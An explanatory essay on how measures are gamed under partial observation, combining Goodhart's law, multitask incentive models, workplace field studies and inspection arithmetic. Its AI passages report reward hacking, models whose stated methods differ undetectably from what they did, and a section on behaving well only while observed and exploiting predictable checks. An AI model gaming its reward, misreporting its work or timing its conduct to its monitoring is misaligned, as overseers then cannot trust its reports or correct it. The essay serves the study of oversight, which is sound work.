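# Limited oversight: how measures are gamed where the overseer cannot see

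## Measures, proxies and what an overseer can see

People who judge others' work usually rely on a number or a record that stands in for what they want, and they usually see only part of the work. For example, a supervisor in a parcel depot might count how many parcels each worker sorts in a shift. Damaged parcels go out on the vans with the rest, so she cannot tell how many there were or who damaged them. A worker who throws parcels sorts more than one who sets them down, so he looks like the better worker.

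The *goal* is what the supervisor wants, parcels sorted and intact, whether or not anyone can observe it. The *measure*, or proxy, is the count, the observed quantity she uses to judge or reward in place of the goal. The supervisor is the *overseer*, a role that a manager, an auditor, a regulator, a lender, a human rater or a monitoring program can fill. The *agent* is the person, organisation or AI system whose conduct the overseer judges by the measure.

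*Gaming* means raising or protecting the measure in a way that does not serve the goal, with or without intent. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, defines it slightly more narrowly, as "reactive subversion". This includes both hitting a target while missing its point and letting performance slip where no target applies. In one example, which a voter raised when confronting Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign, family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, and in many areas patients could no longer book an appointment further ahead than that.

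The supervisor's difficulty has a simple formal description. Write *s* for a state of the world, meaning everything that happened on a shift, and O(*s*) for what the overseer sees of it. *Partial observation* is the situation in which two states *s* and *s′* differ in value but O(*s*) = O(*s′*). Three shifts at the depot show it:

| Shift | Sorted | Damaged | What the supervisor sees | Intact parcels |
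| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady and careful | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Fast and careful | 1,200 | 12 | 1,200 | 1,188 |
| Fast and careless | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 | 900 |

The two fast shifts differ by 288 intact parcels but look identical from her desk. She can compute a measure only from what she sees, so any measure she devises must give both shifts the same score. The damage is the *unobserved part*, meaning a task, time, place or record that does not affect what the overseer sees. *Coverage* is the share of tasks, times or places that she does observe.

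There are now similar cases involving AI systems. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems follow instructions about how to do a task, considers a model that writes that it will read each file individually. The model may then open the files one at a time or fetch them all in a single batch, but the sentence is the same either way. Nine human raters who had only the text could not reliably tell which the model had done.

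Bevan and Hood describe the problem across a whole health service. They argue that when the reported figures show a hospital has met its targets, any of four things may be true. All may be well. The hospital may have met the targets by neglecting work that nobody measures. It may have produced good figures through actions that defeat the purpose of the targets. Or it may have missed the targets and falsified the data. Officials who do not know how honest their hospitals are cannot tell which of these has happened.

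### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four variants

Most discussions of the subject start from a remark by the British economist Charles Goodhart in a 1975 paper on monetary policy: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Central banks had been targeting whichever money-supply figure had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the figures the banks had picked, according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a central-banking blog post in Goodhart's voice. The post also describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it.

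The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. In a 1976 paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he set out what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

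Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People distrusted the votes and trusted the census, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, and he thought they were right. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

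Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a measure and a goal come apart under pressure into four variants:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest lucky errors.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, its ordinary relation to the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the overseer intervenes to raise the measure, and the intervention itself breaks the link to the goal.
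- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own breaks the link.

Partial observation most directly enables the adversarial variant. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the agent raises the measure by changing a cause that the overseer did not observe or assumed was constant. They name the pattern after a story, possibly apocryphal, in which British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. At the depot, the unobserved cause is how roughly a worker handles the parcels.

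Limited oversight can also contribute to the extremal variant, because an unrecorded factor may do little harm at ordinary speeds and a great deal at high ones. Noise alone is enough to produce the regressional variant. The causal variant can occur even when there is no uncertainty and the overseer understands the system completely.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists partial observation and Goodhart's law as separate sources of "reward hacking", the usual name for gaming by an AI system. In its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, can pour the bleach down the drain. A better view of the office would fix the first problem. In the second, the designers can already see how much bleach the robot uses, but they have attached the reward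 to the wrong thing.

### Noise, a wrong measure and an unobserved part

A measure can fail because it is noisy, wrong or incomplete. These failures have different effects when someone is under pressure to score well, though people often confuse them.

The first case is noise, where M = G + error. Suppose nobody damages parcels but the depot's scanner miscounts at random. Workers' true output averages 1,000 parcels with a standard deviation of 40, and the scanner's error averages zero with a standard deviation of 30. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a worker's true lead over the average is the recorded lead multiplied by 40² / (40² + 30²), or 0.64. A worker with a count of 1,050 has probably sorted about 1,032 parcels, and one with 1,100 about 1,064. On average, the scanner overstates the output of the workers with the highest counts, but a higher count is still evidence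 of more sorted parcels.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a general version of this in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for ever higher values of the measure also selects for ever higher values of the goal. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the top scorers.

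Optimising a noisy measure stops being benign when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a good result. If the errors are independent of the goal, the expected value of the goal stops rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany poor results, and the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. So noise alone can ruin a goal, though how often real measures have such errors remains an open question.

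An overseer can also see everything and still reward the wrong thing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the clean rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively to the owner, who can see all of them but gives the robot one point per room. If the robot has time for either the attic and the bedroom or the kitchen alone, it cleans the two rooms and earns 2 points instead of 1. The owner gets a value of 2.5 instead of 3, and has to change the points to fix this, since watching more closely will not help. Campbell describes the same problem in Soviet nail factories, which made the largest nails when planners set targets by weight and the smallest when they set targets by number.

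Now suppose each clean room is worth 1, but the owner can see only the attic. A clean attic scores 1, so the measure is accurate for the attic, but a clean bedroom and kitchen together score 0 despite being worth 2. The robot cleans the attic, and the owner sees nothing wrong. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives a similar example from schools. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of the measured outcome, then science, art and physical education make up none of it.

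Both of these last two faults meet Skalse and colleagues' formal test for gaming. In the cleaning example, gaming is possible exactly when the measure and the true value rank some two sets of rooms in opposite orders, and this is true for both robots. The faults differ in what the owner can find out. An owner who scores the rooms badly can still notice that the kitchen is filthy and correct the scoring, but an owner who never sees the kitchen gets no such prompt.

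### The five conditions

Partial observation does not by itself lead to gaming. A supervisor may see very little of what her workers do and still get good work. The argument that a measure can be gamed unseen needs five premises:

1. The agent's reward depends only on what the overseer observes.
2. Some states that differ in value look the same to the overseer.
3. The agent knows, or finds by trial and error, which parts the overseer observes.
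4. Moving effort or harm into the unobserved part costs the agent less than real improvement would.
5. The overseer does not fully discount the measure for what she cannot see.

At the depot, a worker who sorts 1,000 parcels a shift wants a better bonus. He could learn to sort 1,200 carefully, but throwing them is easier and earns the same bonus because the count is the same, so he throws them. The count rises by 20 per cent while the number of intact parcels falls from 990 to 900. The supervisor takes the count at face value and believes that things have improved. Under pressure, then, the measure holds or rises while the goal falls, and she cannot detect the fall from the measure.

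How far the goal falls depends on the size of the hidden harm, and it need not fall at all. If the worker who speeds up to 1,200 damages fewer than 210 parcels, the depot still does better than the 990 it had before, though by less than the count suggests. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economists' multitask model of incentives to AI systems and proves the more modest claim that an agent responding to an evaluation of only some dimensions of quality will deliver less than the best it could have achieved with the same resources. Only evidence can settle whether it also delivers less than it did before the evaluation began.

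The training of AI systems shows the missing warning most clearly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards behaviour that human raters prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' preferences and supplies the score. Engineers typically watch that score and a figure for how far the trained model has drifted from its starting point. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on measurement failures that nobody notices, cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, past a certain amount of drift, quality fell while the score kept rising. Neither figure revealed the problem. The decline showed up only in a separate evaluation, which served as a *second measure*, an independent observation of the same goal used to test the first. According to the paper, developers often skip this step or leave it until the end of training.

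Each premise can be false, and the argument fails if any of them is. The first is that the reward motivates the agent, which is not always true. Bevan and Hood describe St George's, a London hospital trust that in 2000 twice drew attention to its own bad runs of heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme before the government could withdraw its status. They call such agents "saints" and do not suggest building a system of control that relies on them.

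A more serious objection is that a sensible overseer knows she sees only part of what happens and can discount what she sees accordingly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that in theory there is always a reward, based only on actions and observations, that is equivalent to rewarding the true goal. It scores the agent on what the observations imply about the hidden state. But the paper says such a reward is often prohibitively hard to use in practice.

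The depot shows part of the reason. If a supervisor knew that a count of 1,200 usually comes with 300 damaged parcels, she could pay for only 900, and nobody would gain by throwing parcels. But a worker who sorted 1,200 with care would then earn less than one who sorted 1,000, because the supervisor could not tell him from a worker who throws parcels. She would also need a source other than the count to learn the figure of 300.

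### Why gaming needs no intent

The third condition does not require anyone to study what the supervisor can see and plan around it. A system of rewards can produce the same result even when everyone in it is what Bevan and Hood call an "honest trier". Bevan and Hood themselves tie gaming to motive. They attribute it to people who will play the system when they have reason and opportunity, and to those who reject its goals outright. In their scheme, honest triers do not game at all.

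Suppose the depot employs 100 workers. Half are careful and sort 1,000 parcels a shift, of which 990 stay intact. The other half are rough and sort 1,200, of which 900 stay intact. None of them knows what the supervisor measures, and none changes how he works. Each quarter she lets go the 20 workers with the lowest counts and hires 20 replacements, half of them careful and half rough. After four quarters, 90 of the 100 workers are rough. The average count has risen from 1,100 to 1,180, and the average number of intact parcels has dropped from 945 to 909. By keeping the workers with the highest counts, the supervisor has selected for rough handling that she cannot see, even though nobody has cheated.

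Training an AI system by reward works much the same way, with behaviours in place of workers. The system tries many outputs, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. It reinforces an output that scored well because the raters missed something just as much as one that deserved its score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the outcome as probability shifting towards outputs that score highly while true quality declines.

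Wang and Huang assume only that an AI system behaves *as if* it maximised its evaluation, a standard assumption in economics, and not that it literally tries to. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise allows that agents may run into a measure's flaws by accident as well as exploit them on purpose. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarising the research on reward hacking, concludes that the gap between measure and goal widens with pressure and is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent".

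The clearest example involves no agent capable of intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps and recombines the designs that score best, was meant to evolve a circuit that kept time. It instead evolved a radio that picked up the regular signal from a nearby computer.

Intent still matters, mostly because it speeds up gaming. A worker who knows that nobody checks for damage can start throwing parcels today, whereas selection took a year to have the same effect. Selection and intent can also reinforce each other. Bevan and Hood describe a "Gresham's law" of gaming, named after the rule that bad money drives out good, in which honest managers see others penalized for truthfully reporting poor figures and begin to game as well.

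## Work that no measure records

Around 1990, American educators were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and skill in writing and speaking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model in which the opponents can be right, and this model is still the usual starting point for thinking about work that is not measured.

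### The multitask model

An agent divides his effort among several tasks. Write t = (t₁, …, tₙ) for the effort he gives to each, and C(t) for what it costs him in tiredness, boredom or lost leisure. His effort brings the employer a benefit B(t), which she may not be able to observe. What she does observe is a set of signals,

x = μ(t) + ε,

where μ(t) is the average reading that those efforts produce and ε is normally distributed noise. A task that does not affect μ(t) is an unobserved part. She pays a wage that is linear in the signals,

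w = αᵀx + β,

where β is a fixed salary and each entry of α is the bonus for one more unit of one signal.

The agent dislikes risk, and *r* measures how much. The contract is worth αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα to him, which is his expected pay, minus the cost of his effort, minus a deduction for the uncertainty in his income caused by noise with covariance Σ. His effort affects only the expected bonus and the cost, so he adds effort to a task until one more unit would raise both by the same amount. If each signal equals effort plus noise, then αᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for every task he works at, where Cᵢ(t) is the cost of one more unit of effort on task i.

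For much of the paper Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost of effort depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. With two tasks, he will then work at both only if they pay at the same rate (α₁ = α₂). If the first pays more, he will move all his hours to it. An employer who cannot measure the second task cannot pay for it, so α₂ = 0. To get any of it done she must set α₁ to zero as well, even if she can measure the first task perfectly.

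This advice depends on people doing some work without a bonus. The model assumes that they willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and that up to that amount they do not mind how the employer asks them to divide it between tasks.

For example, a worker's output might be worth the square root of quantity times quality. On a fixed wage he gives 8 units of effort, and the employer asks him to split them evenly, so his output is worth √(4 × 4) = 4. She then offers a bonus for quantity. He increases his effort to 10 units but puts them all into quantity, so his output is worth √(10 × 0) = 0. Even a tiny bonus would reduce the value to zero, because any bonus makes quantity pay better than quality.

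Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version for a builder remodelling a house. The owner can see whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to her. The best linear contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder does not mind risk. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and check quality, often do. They admit that homeowners' repeated design changes are another plausible explanation.

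Fast-food chains also fit the model. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no bonus tied to sales or profit. Unlike a salaried manager, a franchisee owns the long-run value of his restaurant, so he has a reason to look after it even when current sales pay well. Patterns like this show only that the model is consistent with how firms behave.

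### Tasks that compete and tasks that help each other

The result is extreme because the assumption is. In practice a faster worker may lose only some of his care, or none. When the second task is invisible and noise does not matter, the more general formula for the best bonus on the first is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of each task. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the extra cost of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second task's extra cost rises as more of it is done. The bonus should be smaller than the first task alone would justify if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and larger if doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

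Suppose it costs the same worker ½a² + ½b² + cab to give *a* extra units to quantity and *b* extra units to quality, beyond his usual 4 and 4. Here *c* sets how strongly the tasks compete, and *c* = 1 is the earlier case in which only total effort matters.

| How the tasks interact | Best bonus | Effort on quantity | Effort on quality | Value of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compete for every unit (c = 1) | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
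| Compete in part (c = 0.5) | 0.21 | 4.28 | 3.86 | 4.06 |
| Independent (c = 0) | 0.47 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Help each other (c = −0.5) | 0.74 | 4.98 | 4.49 | 4.73 |

When the tasks partly compete for effort, the bonus lowers quality somewhat but is still worth paying. So a drop in unmeasured quality does not by itself show that an incentive was a mistake.

### Why the distortion does not depend on risk

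Economists had usually explained weak bonuses by the agent's dislike of risk. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) goes through the case of an agent who doesn't mind risk. The employer can in effect rent him the whole operation for a fixed fee, and he chooses the best level of effort because he keeps everything he produces.

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that the solution generally fails when the agent's pay depends on something other than what the employer values. The agent then responds to the wrong rewards even if he is indifferent to risk, and how well the best contract works depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. If a worker at the parcel depot paid a fee for the sorting line and collected the full value of every parcel he sorted, he would still bear none of the cost of the ones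 he broke. Averaging his count over a year would remove the noise but would not make him bear that cost.

Holmström says that 25 years of work on incentives taught him that strong financial rewards inside firms can be "very dysfunctional". His example is Wells Fargo, the American bank where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

### Objectives that leave something out

The worker's output in the example cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the loss has no such limit. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. The person gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps optimizing that objective for as long as it can.

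Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective covers only revenue and engagement. With some illustrative starting values, and assuming that no attribute can go below zero, the service might develop like this:

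| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measure | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the partial objective helps at first, because the service has plenty of diversity and well-being and little revenue. The measure keeps rising after that, but small gains in it come with large losses in what the designers value.

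Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also prove that total value will eventually fall below any level one cares to name, however the system does its optimising, provided that two conditions hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason: each further unit of revenue adds less value for the resources it uses.
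- At least one omitted attribute can fall very far. If diversity cannot go below zero, the damage has a limit.

The guarantee fails without the first condition, and the paper gives an example of an incomplete objective that does no such damage. When both conditions hold, the result is much stronger than Wang and Huang's, who show only that the agent delivers less than the best it could.

In the model, a system that holds every omitted attribute constant cannot harm any of them. The person can also prevent harm by revising the objective at short intervals to name the attributes that matter most to her at that point, provided the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. But the model assumes that she sees the full state of the world before each revision. A designer who left out well-being because she could not measure it would not know when to put it back in.

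Reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, were favourable overall about *Consequences of Misaligned AI* but had doubts about how far its theorem applies to "current real world settings" (NeurIPS, 2020). Their concern seems fair, because few real systems optimise one fixed objective indefinitely and the theorem does not establish how soon the decline begins.

Later formal work reaches similar conclusions by other routes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that an objective can include the real goal and still fail badly. In its example, the objective also gives a reward, one-twentieth the size of the goal's, for reaching a state that is only useful as a step towards the goal. After reaching the goal, an agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step.

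Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on the information about human preferences that a designer would have to supply before a very capable agent could safely maximise an objective based on outcomes. The bound is the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes the agent needs to know about. The agent needs to know about many because most will turn out to be unreachable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that picking out a single outcome would take terabytes and that the agent would need to know about millions or billions of outcomes.

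Their main theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. This is a very strong assumption, because people's preferences have much structure that a system could learn. They relax it by grouping similar outcomes together and argue that the bound stays large, but leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also prove that an agent under the right amount of restraint can do better than no agent. In the recommendation example, this would mean stopping at 5, 5, 5 and 5.

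### Hidden defects in five Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) looked for the trade-off in an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, in southeastern China. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 per cent of products for quality and did not record who had made each one, so workers had little reason to expect trouble over faulty products.

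The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked everything the workers produced and counted each worker's mistakes hour by hour. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The target averaged 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

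The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent compared with the encouraging letter. The defect figure comes from a regression that compares workers with themselves and uses the logarithm of the defect rate. The difference in simple averages is smaller. Workers made about 12 mistakes per 1,000 opportunities after the encouraging letter and 16 with the bonus, a difference that is only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

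Output still rose after the researchers subtracted the defects. So the managers' count exaggerated the improvement, but performance on the actual goal did not fall, as long as a defect does no more harm than the loss of the item. A defect in a burglar alarm might do much more harm than that.

The encouraging letter raised output by 9.4 per cent over the baseline, and in the same kind of regression the defect rate did not rise significantly. These workers could evidently speed up somewhat without getting sloppier, but they did get sloppier under the bonus.

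Nearly all of the effect came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29.0 per cent and their defect rate by 97.0 per cent. Workers normally paid a piece rate (a fixed sum per item) produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no significant change in defects. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant trade-off only for the flat-wage group.

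Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could. If so, the workers had little room to trade care for speed during the experiment, and according to the model they would have made that trade long before, when they first went onto piece rates. The experiment therefore does not show that piece rates protect quality.

### Recorded hours and unrecorded speeding

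American truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours per shift, and many earn more by covering more miles. Many used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017 the US Department of Transportation required nearly all semi-trucks to carry electronic logging devices, which record working hours and are hard to manipulate. The department had estimated that this would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

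The devices made it much easier to see whether a driver kept to the limit, but not how he used the time. Suppose a driver used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours and write down 11. To cover the same distance legally, he has to average almost 55 miles an hour instead of 50.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) call this kind of reaction "offense displacement", a term from criminology. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier.

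Among carriers with a single truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43 per cent after the mandate, as intended, but violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26 per cent. The three researchers had reported an earlier analysis in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019), which found that the worst hours violations fell by about 36 per cent at first and by more than half once the government strictly enforced the mandate.

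The electronic logging device mandate was meant to reduce crashes, but they did not fall. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the study found that accidents rose 11.6 per cent for independent owner-operators and 9 per cent for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. In the university's summary *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop says the increase in unsafe driving probably caused the rise in accidents. The university's other summary says only that the mandate may have made the roads less safe.

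The more cautious wording is better because a one-truck business differs from a giant carrier in many ways, and anything else that affected small carriers in 2018 could look like an effect of the devices. The evidence that crashes did not fall as the government had predicted is stronger than the evidence that the devices caused more crashes.

### Keystrokes as a measure of work

Employers who cannot see their staff at home sometimes count keystrokes, mouse movements or minutes of activity. Reading a contract, thinking through a problem or talking on the phone barely registers in these counts.

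In 2023 Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of a consultant at the insurer IAG who worked from home. The company had examined her computer activity over 49 working days and found an average of 54 keystrokes an hour. It also had separate evidence that she had missed deadlines and meetings, which is a good reason to believe the low count.

High activity counts are less trustworthy because they are easy to fake. Bloomberg reported from regulatory filings that Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees in 2024 over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. The filings did not make clear whether they had been working at home. Small devices that keep a computer's cursor moving are widely available, so an employee can satisfy this kind of measure without doing any work.

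In a 2025 survey by Britain's Chartered Management Institute, about a third of managers said their organisation monitored employees' online activity. The figure includes monitoring of email and web browsing, and it doesn't show how many employers judge anyone by keystrokes.

### When unrecorded work holds up

The best-known counterexample comes from single-teacher village schools in Rajasthan, India. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied 113 of these schools, all run by a charity. In 57 schools chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. Pay did not depend on the quality of the teaching, which the photographs could not show.

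Teachers were absent on 42 per cent of days in the ordinary schools and 21 per cent in the schools with cameras. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the schools with cameras. On unannounced visits, the researchers found that teachers who were present in these schools were as likely to be teaching as those present in the ordinary schools.

In the model's terms, attendance and teaching complemented each other. A teacher has to be in the classroom to teach, and once he is there with the children, teaching them takes little extra effort. The pay scheme therefore gave him no reason to put less effort into teaching, which was not measured. A bonus for filling in worksheets might have drawn effort away from teaching, since worksheets take time a teacher could spend explaining things.

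In the experiments in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), people on piece rates did better work than people on a flat wage, which the basic model does not predict. The researchers suggest that this is because workers don't know how closely the employer can check quality. An employer who pays by the piece would be foolish not to check, so workers infer that she does and take care.

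According to Hong and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories found that a bonus for quantity did not lower quality on tasks where managers could observe quality. In a well-known American study of piece rates, workers who installed car windscreens had to redo faulty ones at their own cost. Many of the studies that found little or no trade-off between quantity and quality took place in settings like these, where managers could see quality even if they did not pay for it. These studies are therefore weak evidence about work that managers cannot see.

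In an experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees to submit their reports on time, and the referees became faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not suffer, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter.

Workers who believe their work is checked can thus keep up its quality even when nobody pays them for quality, but only as long as they keep believing it. Some of the studies that found no loss of quality used temporary workers, who had little time to find out what the employer really checked. The Fujian workers were regular employees and had good reason to think that nobody would trace a faulty clock back to them.

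## Behaving well only while observed

An overseer who cannot watch all the time has to choose when to look. Whether the agent can exploit the times she isn't looking depends on whether he knows or can find out which parts she observes, which is the third of the five conditions. The *monitoring gap* is the difference in conduct between observed and unobserved times or places, and this section deals with times.

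Inspection is *predictable* if the agent can tell, before he acts, whether the overseer will observe him, and *random* if he cannot. Even a schedule drawn by lot becomes predictable once he sees a copy. An agent who cannot tell the inspected days from the others has no reason to treat them differently, so there will be no monitoring gap, though he may still behave badly every day.

### The arithmetic of inspection

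Suppose a camera at a parcel depot records every shift, but the supervisor only has time to watch one day's recording in six. A worker who throws parcels gains *g* a day in bonus, but the supervisor fines him *F* if she watches that day's recording.

If she picks the day at random and keeps it secret, he has a one-in-six chance of being fined on any day he throws parcels. Throwing them then costs him F/6 a day on average, so he will handle them carefully if F is greater than 6g. If she announces the day instead, he will be careful on that day as long as F is greater than g. He can throw parcels on the other five days without risking a fine, so increasing the fine won't stop him.

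A secret inspection is far better when the fine is large, but an announced one is better when the fine is moderate, such as F = 4g. With a secret inspection, he gains g a day by throwing parcels and loses 4g/6 a day on average, which leaves him g/3 better off, so he throws them on all six days. With an announced inspection, he would lose 3g by throwing parcels on the day he knows she will watch, so he is careful that day, and she gets one good day in six instead of none.

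| Fine | Careful days in six if the day is secret | Careful days in six if she announces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5g | 0 | 0 |
| 4g | 0 | 1 |
| 8g | 6 | 1 |

The table leaves out what the supervisor learns. With a fine of 4g and a secret day, she sees thrown parcels on every recording she watches and correctly concludes that the work is bad. With an announced day, every recording she watches shows careful work, although parcels are handled roughly on the other five days out of six. Announcing the day gets her one day of careful work but removes her only accurate measure of the other five. An overseer who mainly needs to know how the work is done may therefore prefer a secret inspection even when it deters nobody.

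### When to announce what will be checked

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) used the same reasoning to ask whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover. Some defenders of high-stakes testing accept that pupils may learn only what is tested, but argue that for many this is better than learning nothing. Lazear concluded that the best rule depends on the costs of learning and monitoring.

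In a simple version, a syllabus has six chapters and the exam covers one. Knowing the right chapter is worth V to a pupil, and learning any chapter takes effort c. If she does not know which one the exam will cover, each chapter has a one-in-six chance of being the right one. An able pupil, for whom c is less than V/6, learns all six, while a struggling pupil, for whom c is between V/6 and V, learns none. If the teacher announces the chapter, both pupils learn only that chapter.

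Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard and keeping them vaguer for abler pupils. In a mixed class, either approach means some pupils learn less than they would under the other. Suppose 20 pupils in a class of 100 are able. If the test topic is secret, those 20 learn 120 chapters between them and the other 80 learn nothing. If it is announced, every pupil learns one chapter, for a total of 100.

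The same logic applies to police on a long road. If they can cover so little of it that drivers who didn't know their locations would risk speeding everywhere, they do better to announce where they are, so that drivers at least slow down there.

The supervisor could also disclose only part of her schedule. With a fine of 4g, she could tell the worker that she will watch one of three named days without telling him which. The chance of a fine on each of those days is one in three, so throwing parcels costs him 4g/3 on average, which is more than he gains. She gets three careful days from one inspection, provided he does not find out which day she watched until all three are over.

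Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best to concentrate their surveillance in occasional bursts instead of spreading it evenly.

### Workers who did not respond to checking

All of this assumes that the agent cheats whenever he gains by it on average. Economists call him a "rational cheater". *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment on how many real employees fit that description. The employees were call-centre workers who asked people for donations. They earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing pledges.

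The employer checked pledges by phoning some of the supposed donors. During the experiment, it varied how strict the checking appeared by changing how many of the false pledges it found were reported to the workers as bad calls. It could then compare the number of false pledges when checking seemed strict with the number when it seemed lax.

As the model predicts, a significant fraction of the workers cheated more when they thought they were less likely to get caught, but a substantial proportion did not change their behavior. Workers who thought their employer treated them badly were more inclined to take advantage of the lower risk. The experiment varied how much the employer checked the workers, not how well it treated them, so it cannot establish that better treatment would have made them more honest.

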